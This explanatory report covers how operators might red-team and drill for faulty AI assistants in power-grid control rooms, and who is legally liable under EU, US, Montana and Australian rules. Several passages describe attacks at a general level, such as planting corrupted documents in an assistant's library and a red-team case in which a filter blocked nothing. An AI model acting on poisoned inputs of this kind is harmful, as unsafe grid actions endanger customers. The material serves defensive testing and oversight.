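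According to CNAS (2025), expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and the government is trying to catch up. Taylor writes that the original NIST team lacked both the money and the access to work inside the leading developers, and that this hasn't changed. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established security firms. Those firms would bring more staff and long experience of break-ins, though probably less knowledge of how models misbehave.

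Neither group knows much about switching actions. A utility that wants its control room tested may do better to borrow engineers from a neighbouring utility. They could plant the bad document, watch the shift and time each stage. They would recognise an unsafe switching action, though they would miss faults deep inside the model.

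## How can red-teaming test people and organisations as well as models?

In AI, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model produce something wrong or harmful, but the older practice tested plans and the people who made them. Engineers are also red-teaming when they plant a bad document in a control room and time the shift's response, though many AI developers wouldn't call it that.

### From war games to chatbots

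In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers trained with *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for their own army and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to those colours. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

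Red teams later also began to challenge their own side's thinking, which can be useful even if they don't attack anything. After its analysts failed to foresee the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing views. The US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth after the intelligence failures of the early 2000s and taught officers to question assumptions and resist groupthink.

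Computer security adopted red-teaming, and the US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems. Modern teams test people as well as technology. They break into networks, talk their way into buildings, trick employees and check whether the defenders notice.

People and organisations mostly dropped out of red-teaming when the term reached AI. Less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the DEF CON hacker conference hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, in which visitors tried to make chatbots misbehave. Majumdar and colleagues cite a definition in which participants "interact with the LLM [large language model] under test" to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. That definition leaves out the night shift, its manager and the fallback. The narrower focus is understandable, because developers have access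 to the model but not to the customer's control room, and bad outputs are easy to count.

### Testing the system around the model

Majumdar and colleagues want to keep model testing but add broader testing that covers seven stages of an AI system's life, from the first proposal to its removal. The table adapts their concerns to the transmission company.

| Stage | A question for the transmission company |
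|---|---|
| Inception | Does sorting incidents need a language model, and what must the assistant never do? |
| Design | What will a tired shift do when the assistant sounds sure of itself? |
| Data | Who may add a manual to the library, and who removes the old ones? |
| Development | Could a change in a supplier's component alter the advice without the vendor noticing? |
| Deployment | Can the company go back to the previous version in the middle of a storm? |
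| Maintenance | Would anyone notice if the advice slowly got worse? |
| Retirement | Which procedures will still assume that the assistant exists after it has gone? |

A few people in a meeting room could start on most of these questions. The first is most useful before the company signs a contract. Pendleton and colleagues warn that problems will become very expensive to fix once AI is built into infrastructure. A utility with many AI tools also needs a way to decide which ones deserve this effort. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) sorts possible uses into four levels of consequence, and a utility could start with those at the highest level.

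Majumdar and colleagues would include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field on the red team as well as engineers, and would have the team report what it finds without blaming anyone. The company has to record and rank every problem, but it only has to fix the serious ones and check that the fixes haven't caused new problems. They call red-teaming without this follow-up "performative".

### Joining the AI and cyber teams

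Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams and cyber red teams each test only half of the system. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. In none of the 69 did a cyber team exploit an AI component. The AI teams always did, but none of their papers reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning for weaknesses or breaking into the ordinary software around the model. The review covers only published papers, and companies that publish nothing may already test both halves.

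Attackers can exploit a weakness in either half of a system, so Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Cyber teams would contribute realistic imitation of attackers, established ways to disclose flaws, and *rules of engagement*, the written agreement on how the team will conduct the test. AI specialists would contribute knowledge of model failures, which are often rare, random and hard to explain.

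Many AI weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have tried for over a decade to stop altered images from fooling classifiers, with little progress. Ordinary computing has a few such problems too, including a family of flaws in modern processors, and engineers cope by adding safeguards around them. Infrastructure operators will likewise often have to address a flaw in a model by changing the organisation, for example by narrowing permissions or setting rules about who may add documents. A retest then has to cover the organisation as well as the model.

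Some specialists object that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that treating it as a cybersecurity problem would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that weaknesses don't divide neatly into AI and cybersecurity problems, because safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and a system can be secure despite an insecure component if the controls around it are good. This is a good answer where there is an attacker, but it is less relevant to a model that goes wrong by itself.

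### Where the two papers differ

Both papers call for tests of whole systems, but they differ on what red-teaming is. Sinha and colleagues say its defining feature is imitating an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues complain that cybersecurity and AI teams have "coopted" the practice as a strictly adversarial exercise.

At the transmission company, a team that imitates attackers would look for ways to corrupt the assistant's documents. It might overlook an out-of-date manual that nobody withdrew, because no attacker is involved. A team that follows Majumdar and colleagues should consider both problems, but it might spend months on meetings and miss a weakness that a skilled intruder would find in a day.

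They also disagree about disclosure. Majumdar and colleagues favour centres that would send reports of AI flaws to everyone affected, with legal protection for testers who act in good faith. Sinha and colleagues argue against building separate institutions for AI when cybersecurity already has them. Majumdar and colleagues are also less sure that cybersecurity's methods will work for AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically.

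Both papers argue for a position without reporting an experiment. Researchers could run one by having two teams examine the same control room and comparing the serious weaknesses each team finds. Until then, a utility could reasonably ask the wider questions before it buys an AI system, and hire a combined team to attack the systems it has installed.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented crisis while a facilitator adds developments. It is cheap and can't damage anything. It tests whether participants know the plan, agree on who decides and have one another's phone numbers, but not whether they would notice a bad AI recommendation on a night shift, because the facilitator has to tell them about it.

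In June 2024 the US agency CISA held a tabletop exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through a security incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise that September. Both fed into a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government can voluntarily share information about such incidents. The playbook concerns cooperation between organisations and doesn't show whether any participant fixed its own plans after the exercises.

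### Simulator drills with AI errors

A simulator drill tests what people do. A real crew runs a simulated grid, and instructors slip bad AI advice in among the good. Observers can time how long the crew takes to catch the bad advice and see whether the crew can still run the grid by hand.

Much of the equipment for such drills already exists because NERC's training standard requires many transmission control rooms to use simulation in emergency training. But few results have been published from drills with a faulty AI assistant, so a utility that wants to run one has to draw on laboratory experiments like Skitka's.

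Drills also have to include sound advice from the AI, and some sessions with no planted errors. Otherwise a crew can do well by rejecting all of it, which in real operation might leave customers without power for no reason.

### Live adversary tests

The EU's financial sector has some of the most demanding live tests. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, regulators select important financial firms for a *threat-led penetration test*, generally at least once every three years. Specialists first study who would want to attack the firm and how. A red team then spends at least twelve weeks trying to get into the live systems. A small control team inside the firm can halt the test if something goes wrong. Nobody else at the firm knows about the test, so it measures whether the defenders detect an intrusion and how they respond. Afterwards, the red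 team and the defenders review the attack together.

The firm must then give its regulator a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems. The regulator certifies only that the test met the rules, not that the firm is secure or has finished its repairs. But the regulator can use the plan to ask about progress later, which is more follow-up than most exercises get.

Detailed findings stay secret, but the Bank of England, whose similar scheme helped inspire the European one, publishes anonymous summaries. These mostly describe familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords, badly configured systems and staff who fall for tricks. The EU rules don't cover electricity companies. A grid company that copied them would need a stricter limit that stopped the red team before it reached any equipment that controls the lines.

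### Cross-company exercises and GridEx

NERC's electricity ISAC has run GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, every two years since 2011. Over two days, staff respond from their own workplaces to a simulated attack as messages about it arrive. Senior executives and officials hold a separate tabletop exercise. GridEx mainly measures whether utilities can work with their neighbours, coordinators and governments.

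Participation has gone up and down. GridEx IV, in 2017, had about 450 organisations and 6,500 people, according to Daily Energy Insider. In 2023 only 252 organisations signed up, the fewest since 2013, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report*. But more than 15,000 people took part that year, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, a rise of 48%, though this was still fewer than in 2017.

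The 2023 exercise produced recommendations on keeping voice and data links working, running the grid during long disruptions to energy markets, and coordinating between industry and government. Manny Cancel, who then led the ISAC, told reporters that lessons were of "no use if we don't put them into practice". Daily Energy Insider reported that the ISAC began an action plan, that the executives met again the following March and agreed with the recommendations, and that several companies had started to act on them.

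There is some evidence that the exercises lead to changes. Earlier reports had recommended involving more small utilities and Canadian organisations, and in 2025 participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%, according to SecurityWeek (2025). Security Magazine credits the exercises with strengthening crisis communication procedures across the industry. The ISAC also supports a smaller drill on that subject. In September 2026, the Department of Energy's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) invited utilities to test whether they could reach a partner organisation over their backup communications.

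None of this shows whether a particular utility fixed the weaknesses it found in itself. Utilities plan and run the communications drill themselves, and NERC's public GridEx reports cover lessons for the industry. NERC's security rules do require many utilities to test their cyber incident plans regularly and update them with what they learn. It is easier for an auditor to confirm that a utility has updated its plan than to confirm that the new plan works.

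GridEx also tests a different problem from the one the night shift faced. SANS Institute describes the 2025 exercise as a test against a coordinated attack by a hostile state, and the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). The next exercise, in 2027, would benefit from including an accidental error by an AI assistant that many utilities share. Utilities would have to find out from one another that they had all received the same bad advice.

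### The advice to chief executives

On 25 November 2026, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure urged chief executives to rank their assets by importance and test how their companies respond and recover. It described recent technology outages as a preview of a more chaotic future, Geller reports.

Chief executives are a sensible audience because they can order the control room, the lawyers and the purchasing department into one exercise, which an IT manager can't. Ranking the assets first also makes sense, because a company that hasn't decided what to restore first will have to decide during the crisis.

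Response and recovery need separate tests because staff on shift might switch off a faulty AI assistant in ten minutes, but the company may need a day or two to find out whether it can manage without it. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, warns that mutual aid may break down in a widespread incident and that many contingency plans cover only isolated events. According to Power Magazine, CISA's CI Fortify programme has infrastructure operators plan on the assumption that attackers are already in the operational technology network and that nobody outside will come to restore it. A serious test of recovery would therefore exclude help from the vendor and neighbouring operators.

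The alliance also wants to develop and test a cross-company protocol that sets out who makes the key decisions for infrastructure in a national emergency, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such a protocol could help when sectors compete for the same fuel or repair crews, but it wouldn't help the night shift, because their crisis could be over before any executive joined a call.

### An exercise for the night shift

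The transmission company could run its own exercise in a simulator, with a copy of the assistant and no connection to the live grid. A control-room crew would take part on its usual night shift, along with the manager on call, an IT engineer and an OT engineer. The vendor, the ISAC and a neighbouring utility would each supply a contact. Engineers from another utility would write the scenario and keep time, so the company couldn't choose an easy scenario.

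The exercise begins the afternoon before, when the neighbouring utility warns the company's usual contact about odd advice. Part of the test is whether the warning reaches the crew, so nobody tells them directly. That night a simulated storm sets off dozens of alarms. The assistant makes several sound recommendations and then an unsafe one, based on an out-of-date procedure that the organisers have left in its library. The manager on call doesn't answer for the first ten minutes, and the vendor's support line is unavailable for an hour.

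Observers start every clock when the unsafe advice appears on the screen.

| Clock | Stops when | Limit | What a slow time may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone says that the advice conflicts with another source | 5 minutes | Too many alarms, or a poor display |
| Doubt | The crew holds the action and starts an independent check | 8 minutes | Fear of blame, or no second source |
| Escalate | Someone with authority to switch off the assistant knows of the problem | 12 minutes | Unclear authority |
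| Switch off | The assistant is off and the fallback is running | 20 minutes | Lost skill, or an untested fallback |
| Warn others | The vendor, the ISAC and the neighbouring utility have the warning | 60 minutes | Waiting for lawyers, or no list of contacts |

These limits are invented, and a real company would set its own beforehand.

The company fails if the crew carries out the unsafe switching, if any clock runs over, or if the crew can't run the simulated grid without the assistant for the rest of the shift. It also fails if the crew rejects more than one in ten of the sound recommendations. The clocks help to show whether the crew or the company's rules were at fault. The rules are at fault if the crew does well by having doubts after six minutes but isn't allowed to switch off the assistant until a manager answers at minute 25.

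Suppose the company has five crews and three of them stop the unsafe action. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that crews catch such errors at least 90% of the time, the company would need 29 runs in a row without a miss. An exercise this small is useful for finding out why two crews went wrong, but the 60% success rate is too imprecise for the company to present as either good or bad.

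Crews tell each other about the tests, so later runs need different errors. CISA and its partners name two risks that could be used: a model that drifts away from the real process over time, and AI that leads staff to bypass a safety procedure.

The crew hears the results the same night, and the written record contains no names. The chief executive receives every finding, each with a responsible manager and a deadline. The vendor gets the technical details, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) gets a version that doesn't identify the company, and the regulator learns how many serious findings there were and how many remain open.

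Three months later, the outside engineers return with a new scenario. Suppose the first exercise produced 12 findings and the company marked nine as fixed, but three of those nine fail the retest. The company would have reported 75% fixed when the real figure was 50%. A checklist would also have shown the filter in CISA's 2024 red-team case as complete, even though it blocked nothing.

### Danger, blame and exercises for show

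A live test on a power grid could cause a blackout, since even a routine scan can crash old control equipment. Agreed limits and a control team that can stop the work reduce the danger, and using a simulator removes most of it. With a simulator, the company learns less about what an intruder could do to the real equipment. For most grids the trade-off is worthwhile, because a simulator lets the company safely study how staff and managers make decisions, which is the hardest part to test any other way.

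Crews who know they are being tested will tend to perform better than usual, even if organisers give little notice and build scenarios from real near misses. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how a crew normally performs, and less informative than a failure, because a crew that misses an error while expecting trouble is unlikely to do better on an ordinary shift.

Staff may also fear that managers will use a drill to find someone to punish. If managers do, crews will learn to hide their doubts or refuse all advice. Leaving names out of the results helps, and so does a written promise not to discipline anyone for a mistake in an exercise. Some managers will object that nothing changes when nobody is to blame, but they can hold a named manager responsible for each repair without punishing the person who exposed the problem.

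It is hard to decide how much to keep secret, because secrecy keeps details from attackers but also protects companies with bad results. GridEx and the Bank of England both publish general lessons and withhold the details, which helps other companies but doesn't let customers compare companies. Telling a regulator how many findings remain unresolved discloses a little more without revealing anything an attacker could use.

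The worry that some exercises are just for show has some basis. Majumdar and colleagues report that AI red-teaming has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging results, so a company can choose an easy scenario and then announce that it passed. Attendance figures like GridEx's don't show whether an exercise was a serious test. Using outside scenario writers, setting limits in advance and retesting make a sham much harder, but they also make the exercise more expensive. A small utility may not have enough staff to run an exercise and the grid at the same time. GridEx's organisers now let utilities that can't manage the full event use its materials afterwards, according to MRO (2025), a regional grid reliability body. A utility with one spare crew could use them for an afternoon tabletop exercise and add a faulty AI assistant to the scenario.

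## Who is legally answerable when AI in infrastructure fails?

Suppose the night shift's switching causes a blackout. The developer trained a model that can't tell a sound document from a corrupted one, and the vendor built a product on it. The transmission company installed the product without a rehearsed fallback, and the shift followed its advice. Each can truthfully say it controlled only part of the outcome. The person who opened the breaker is the easiest to identify, because the log records who did it and when.

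### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Staff made serious mistakes during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the control room also had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators. Staff inferred the level from a tank that stayed full, so they misjudged it. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

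Certification can shift blame onto human operators. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, had met that standard. No certificate covered how pilots and automation work together, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and the car's own emergency braking was off. The local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

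After the Therac-25 radiotherapy overdoses, by contrast, blame fell mainly on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the machine had not performed as designed, the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the facts emerged slowly enough for investigators to find the cause before blame was assigned. The night shift would be in a worse position because a blackout is sudden and public, the assistant had not malfunctioned, and the staff could in principle have refused its advice.

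Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate an idea about public blame, not legal liability. In law, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees cause at work, so the transmission company couldn't normally make the night shift pay. The staff risk their jobs, their professional certificates and, in rare cases, prosecution.

### Four duties

When four parties contribute to a failure, each may owe something different, so it helps to divide the question of who is liable into four duties. The duty to *prevent* means taking reasonable steps before anything goes wrong. The duty to *report* means telling a regulator, or others at risk, what happened. The duty to *explain* means telling the people affected what part the AI played, and the duty to *pay* means compensating them. A utility could pay every claim promptly and still fail to report or explain what its AI assistant had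 advised.

### What counts as high-risk in the European Union

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

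One of the act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding by themselves, makes the category of safety components harder to apply. The recital, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for" the infrastructure to function. One example it gives is a water-pressure monitor. Read literally, this description might exclude AI that runs the pumps, although that AI's failure could do more damage. The recital also excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

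Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a vendor can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a human to approve its output. The vendor can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but components that together influence a decision count as one system. However, the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the draft's infrastructure category as "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

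The transmission company's assistant is a borderline case. The vendor could argue that it only sorts incidents and helps staff, while an engineer would argue that an unsafe switching action can wreck a transformer or cut off a hospital. The engineer's argument is stronger under the new definition, but the vendor is the first to decide how to classify its own product.

### Who must do what under the AI Act

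The act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name the *provider*, here the vendor, and the organisation that uses the system the *deployer*, here the transmission company. If the transmission company set up a general-purpose chatbot to recommend switching actions, it could become the provider itself, with all of a provider's duties.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, ensure it keeps logs and protect it against attacks such as data corruption. The provider must also design it so that people can understand, override and stop it. Under the act, the design should also help staff stay aware of automation bias, though such awareness was only a partial remedy in Skitka's experiment.

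Vendors of infrastructure AI generally check their own compliance. According to the 2026 regulation, biometric systems are the only listed high-risk use that currently involves outside assessors. An AI component in a product such as a pressure vessel may still need an outside check under the law for that product.

*Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, explains that under the act the provider builds the tools for human oversight and the deployer assigns people to use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, those people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of Kasneci and Kasneci's test for real oversight, but they do not expressly mention giving people enough time to check the AI's advice or protecting someone who wrongly refuses it. For example, a company could give its night shift good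 training and full authority to refuse the advice, but only 30 seconds to decide.

Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. This duty might cover an out-of-date manual, but it doesn't clearly require deployers to check where every document came from.

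The act's duty to train staff in AI already applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk level of their systems. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Reporting and explaining under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days if there was "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

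A lawyer could use the word "irreversible" to argue that very few blackouts qualify for the two-day limit, since power came back within days even after the 2003 blackout. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says that industry has criticised many terms in the definition as vague.

The AI Act's reporting duty is narrower still for providers that already have an equivalent duty under another EU law, which have to report only violations of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance would apply this exception to critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. This would avoid duplicate reports, but the authorities that supervise AI might not be told about a blackout. The exception also requires the provider itself to have an equivalent duty, and a small software vendor may have none under NIS2.

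Customers get very little explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to learn what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, such as a loan refusal, but it expressly excludes critical infrastructure, so someone whose power failed could not use this right. The exclusion makes some sense because a detailed public account of a grid's weak points could help an attacker. A short statement that an AI tool had recommended the switching would carry much less risk, but the AI Act doesn't require that either.

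### Later dates, and old systems that stay exempt

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to infrastructure on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the model was first sold, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to other utilities without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

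The exemption is fair to companies that bought in good faith, but it gives vendors a reason to launch products early and then avoid improving them. The effect will depend on which updates regulators treat as significant. Language-model products change so often that many could lose the exemption quickly.

### European duties that don't depend on AI

Two older directives put duties on the infrastructure operator whether or not it uses AI. National laws put both into effect, so details vary.

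NIS2, adopted in 2022, requires companies in sectors such as energy, water and transport to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to plan for continuity. Under Article 20, senior managers must approve and oversee these measures and take training, and they can be held liable if the company breaks the rules. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. These rules make it harder for executives to pass the risk around like the "hot potato" described at CSET's workshop. But the managers' duties cover cybersecurity, so a manager could reasonably think that a model that misreads a sound manual is someone else's responsibility.

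NIS2 also requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. It defines near misses too, but reporting them is voluntary.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, covers hazards of every kind. Companies that a government designates as critical must report events that significantly disrupt an essential service, or could do so, normally within 24 hours. If the night shift refused bad switching advice from an AI, that might count as an event that could have caused a disruption, but a company's lawyers could argue that no event occurred.

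### Who pays in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link where it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. If the AI is a defective component of the product, its developer may be liable alongside the vendor.

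Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, mainly injury and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. A family could claim for a ruined freezer, but a bakery couldn't claim for a day's lost sales, nor could the transmission company claim for its damaged transformer. The two companies would have to rely on a contract or on national law, where they would often need to prove fault.

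The family's claim could also fail if the bad advice came from an old manual that the company had left in the library, because the vendor would say its product had worked properly. The family might have a better claim against a network company after a power surge than after a blackout, because electricity is itself a product under EU law. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a French distribution company counted as a producer of electricity because it changed the voltage.

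### Sector rules in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act. The nearest thing to a national division of responsibilities is a voluntary framework that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in November 2024. Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that it sets out roles for cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators, among others. DHS meant it to be a "living document", according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the framework was meant to complement President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two months later DHS ended the board that had helped to produce the framework. A utility can still copy the framework's division of roles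 into a contract.

Each sector's regulator sets its binding rules. In electricity, NERC's reliability standards have been mandatory since 2007, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards apply to the company that runs the grid, even if another company built its software. A transmission company must employ certified control-room staff and assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. It must also have a monitor that warns staff if the alarm system stops working. Such a monitor would have helped FirstEnergy in 2003, when its alarm system failed without staff noticing.

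No similar standard requires a warning when an AI assistant's advice starts to go wrong. NERC's cybersecurity standards may not cover the assistant. They protect computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes, and a company could argue that an advisory tool doesn't qualify because staff can ignore it. That argument is weak if staff always approve the tool's suggestions.

Nuclear power has stricter rules. At existing commercial reactors, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may operate the controls, and safety-related software needs extensive quality assurance. The commission has been rewriting its regulations under a May 2025 executive order, so these details may change. Nuclear power also has an unusual compensation system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant buys private insurance, and all the plants contribute to a shared fund after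 a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. Victims of a major accident can be paid without first establishing whether the vendor or the plant was more to blame.

Electricity customers are in a much weaker position. State regulators often approve terms that protect a utility from claims over an outage unless it was grossly negligent, and even proof of gross negligence may not be enough to win a claim. During New York City's 1977 blackout, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on a dark staircase. His landlord had the contract for electricity in that part of the building. In 1985 the state's highest court ruled that Consolidated Edison owed Strauss no duty there, partly because the court feared unlimited claims after a blackout.

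### Montana's law on AI control

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires an organisation that lets a "critical" AI system control all or part of a critical facility to write a reasonable risk management policy. The Act mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

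Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the company writes this policy "after deploying the system". Any plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The act names no regulator to read the policy and sets no penalty for failing to write one, and it doesn't define the "consequential decision" that makes a system critical. It also excludes systems that answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language, as long as their terms of use forbid unlawful content. This exclusion would almost certainly cover the night shift's assistant.

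The original bill would have required the company to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed this requirement, which was the closest the bill came to requiring a tested fallback.

### Laws and promises aimed at AI developers

Several newer American laws regulate developers of advanced AI models rather than infrastructure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits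 from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Companies have also made promises to the White House in an accord signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

These audits could reveal that a developer ignores its own safety rules, which a utility would want to know. But the auditors will examine the developer, and they don't have to visit the transmission company, look at its document library or watch the night shift use the assistant. The company's vendor may also be too small for the state laws to cover.

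The 2026 executive orders leave much the same gap. Executive Order 14409 set up the classified benchmark for advanced models, and an order of 29 September directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" without changing its legal definition, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). An executive order directs the government's own agencies, so it can have a regulator use its existing powers, but it can't by itself require a private utility to test an AI assistant.

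### Australia starts from the asset

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 regulates important assets, whatever technology they use. The companies responsible for many of these assets must keep a written programme for managing cyber, staffing, supplier, physical and natural hazards, and their boards must approve an annual report on it. Since amendments in 2024, the regulator can order a company to correct a seriously deficient programme. The government can also intervene directly in a grave cyber incident as a last resort.

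An Australian transmission company therefore doesn't have to decide whether its assistant is a "safety component". If the assistant creates a material risk, the programme should cover it. But a board that has never thought about AI errors could sign a report that leaves them out.

### The night shift under both systems

The table shows how the four duties apply to the running example. The European column is based on the assumptions that the assistant is high-risk and that the new rules apply to it, but neither is certain.

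| Duty | European Union | United States | What nobody has to do in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The vendor must design for oversight, and the company must assign competent staff | The company must meet the grid reliability standards | Test whether a tired shift would catch bad advice |
| Report | A firm that suspects a risk must tell the vendor and the authorities | The company must report a large loss of power | Warn other utilities directly about odd advice |
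| Explain | Regulators and courts can demand records | Regulators and courts can demand records | Tell customers what the AI recommended |
| Pay | The vendor may owe individuals for injury or damaged property | The company often owes little without gross negligence | Cover a shop's lost sales without proof of fault |

EU and American rules differ most in what they require before the storm. In the example, engineers at another firm noticed odd advice from the assistant and told nobody. Under the EU's rules, if that firm had reason to suspect a danger, it would have to stop using the assistant and tell the vendor. If the vendor then concluded that the product broke the rules, it would have to correct it and inform its other customers. The warning could have reached the transmission company weeks before the storm. No general American rule would have required the other firm to tell anyone, since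 CIRCIA's reporting duties have not taken effect and concern cyber incidents.

That chain could still break in Europe. The engineers might think the odd advice too trivial to count as a risk, and the vendor might blame a customer's document instead of its product.

After the blackout, an investigator in either place would find that the company had assigned trained people with authority to refuse the AI's advice. Because the oversight had worked on paper, the operators on shift would appear to have failed, much as the pilots did after the autopilot had met its certification requirements.

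### What a contract can add

A contract can fill many of these gaps if the buyer has enough bargaining power. The transmission company could require the vendor to warn it about faults found at other customers, to delay updates until somebody has tested them, and to hand over logs after an incident.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule, which exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. A developer can also limit its exposure by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If a company turns it into one anyway, the act does not require the developer to hand over documents or help with testing.

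Contracts are less useful for recovering money. Software vendors commonly refuse to cover indirect losses and cap the rest at about a year's fees. Suppose the assistant costs $300,000 a year, and the blackout costs the company $5 million and its customers $45 million. The vendor would then pay at most $300,000, which is 6% of the company's loss and 0.6% of the total. A vendor can't take on a $50 million risk for a $300,000 fee, but the cap leaves the company with nearly all the risk of a product that it can't fully inspect.

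### What insurance covers, and what it now leaves out

Insurance coverage can depend on details that nobody knows on the night of the failure. Cyber policies typically pay after an intrusion, and some also cover accidental failures of a computer system, but many exclude physical damage. Property policies cover physical damage, but in the energy industry they often contain a clause called CL380, which excludes losses from using a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". That clause could exclude a claim for a damaged transformer if an attacker corrupted the document, though the same policy might pay if the document was merely out of date.

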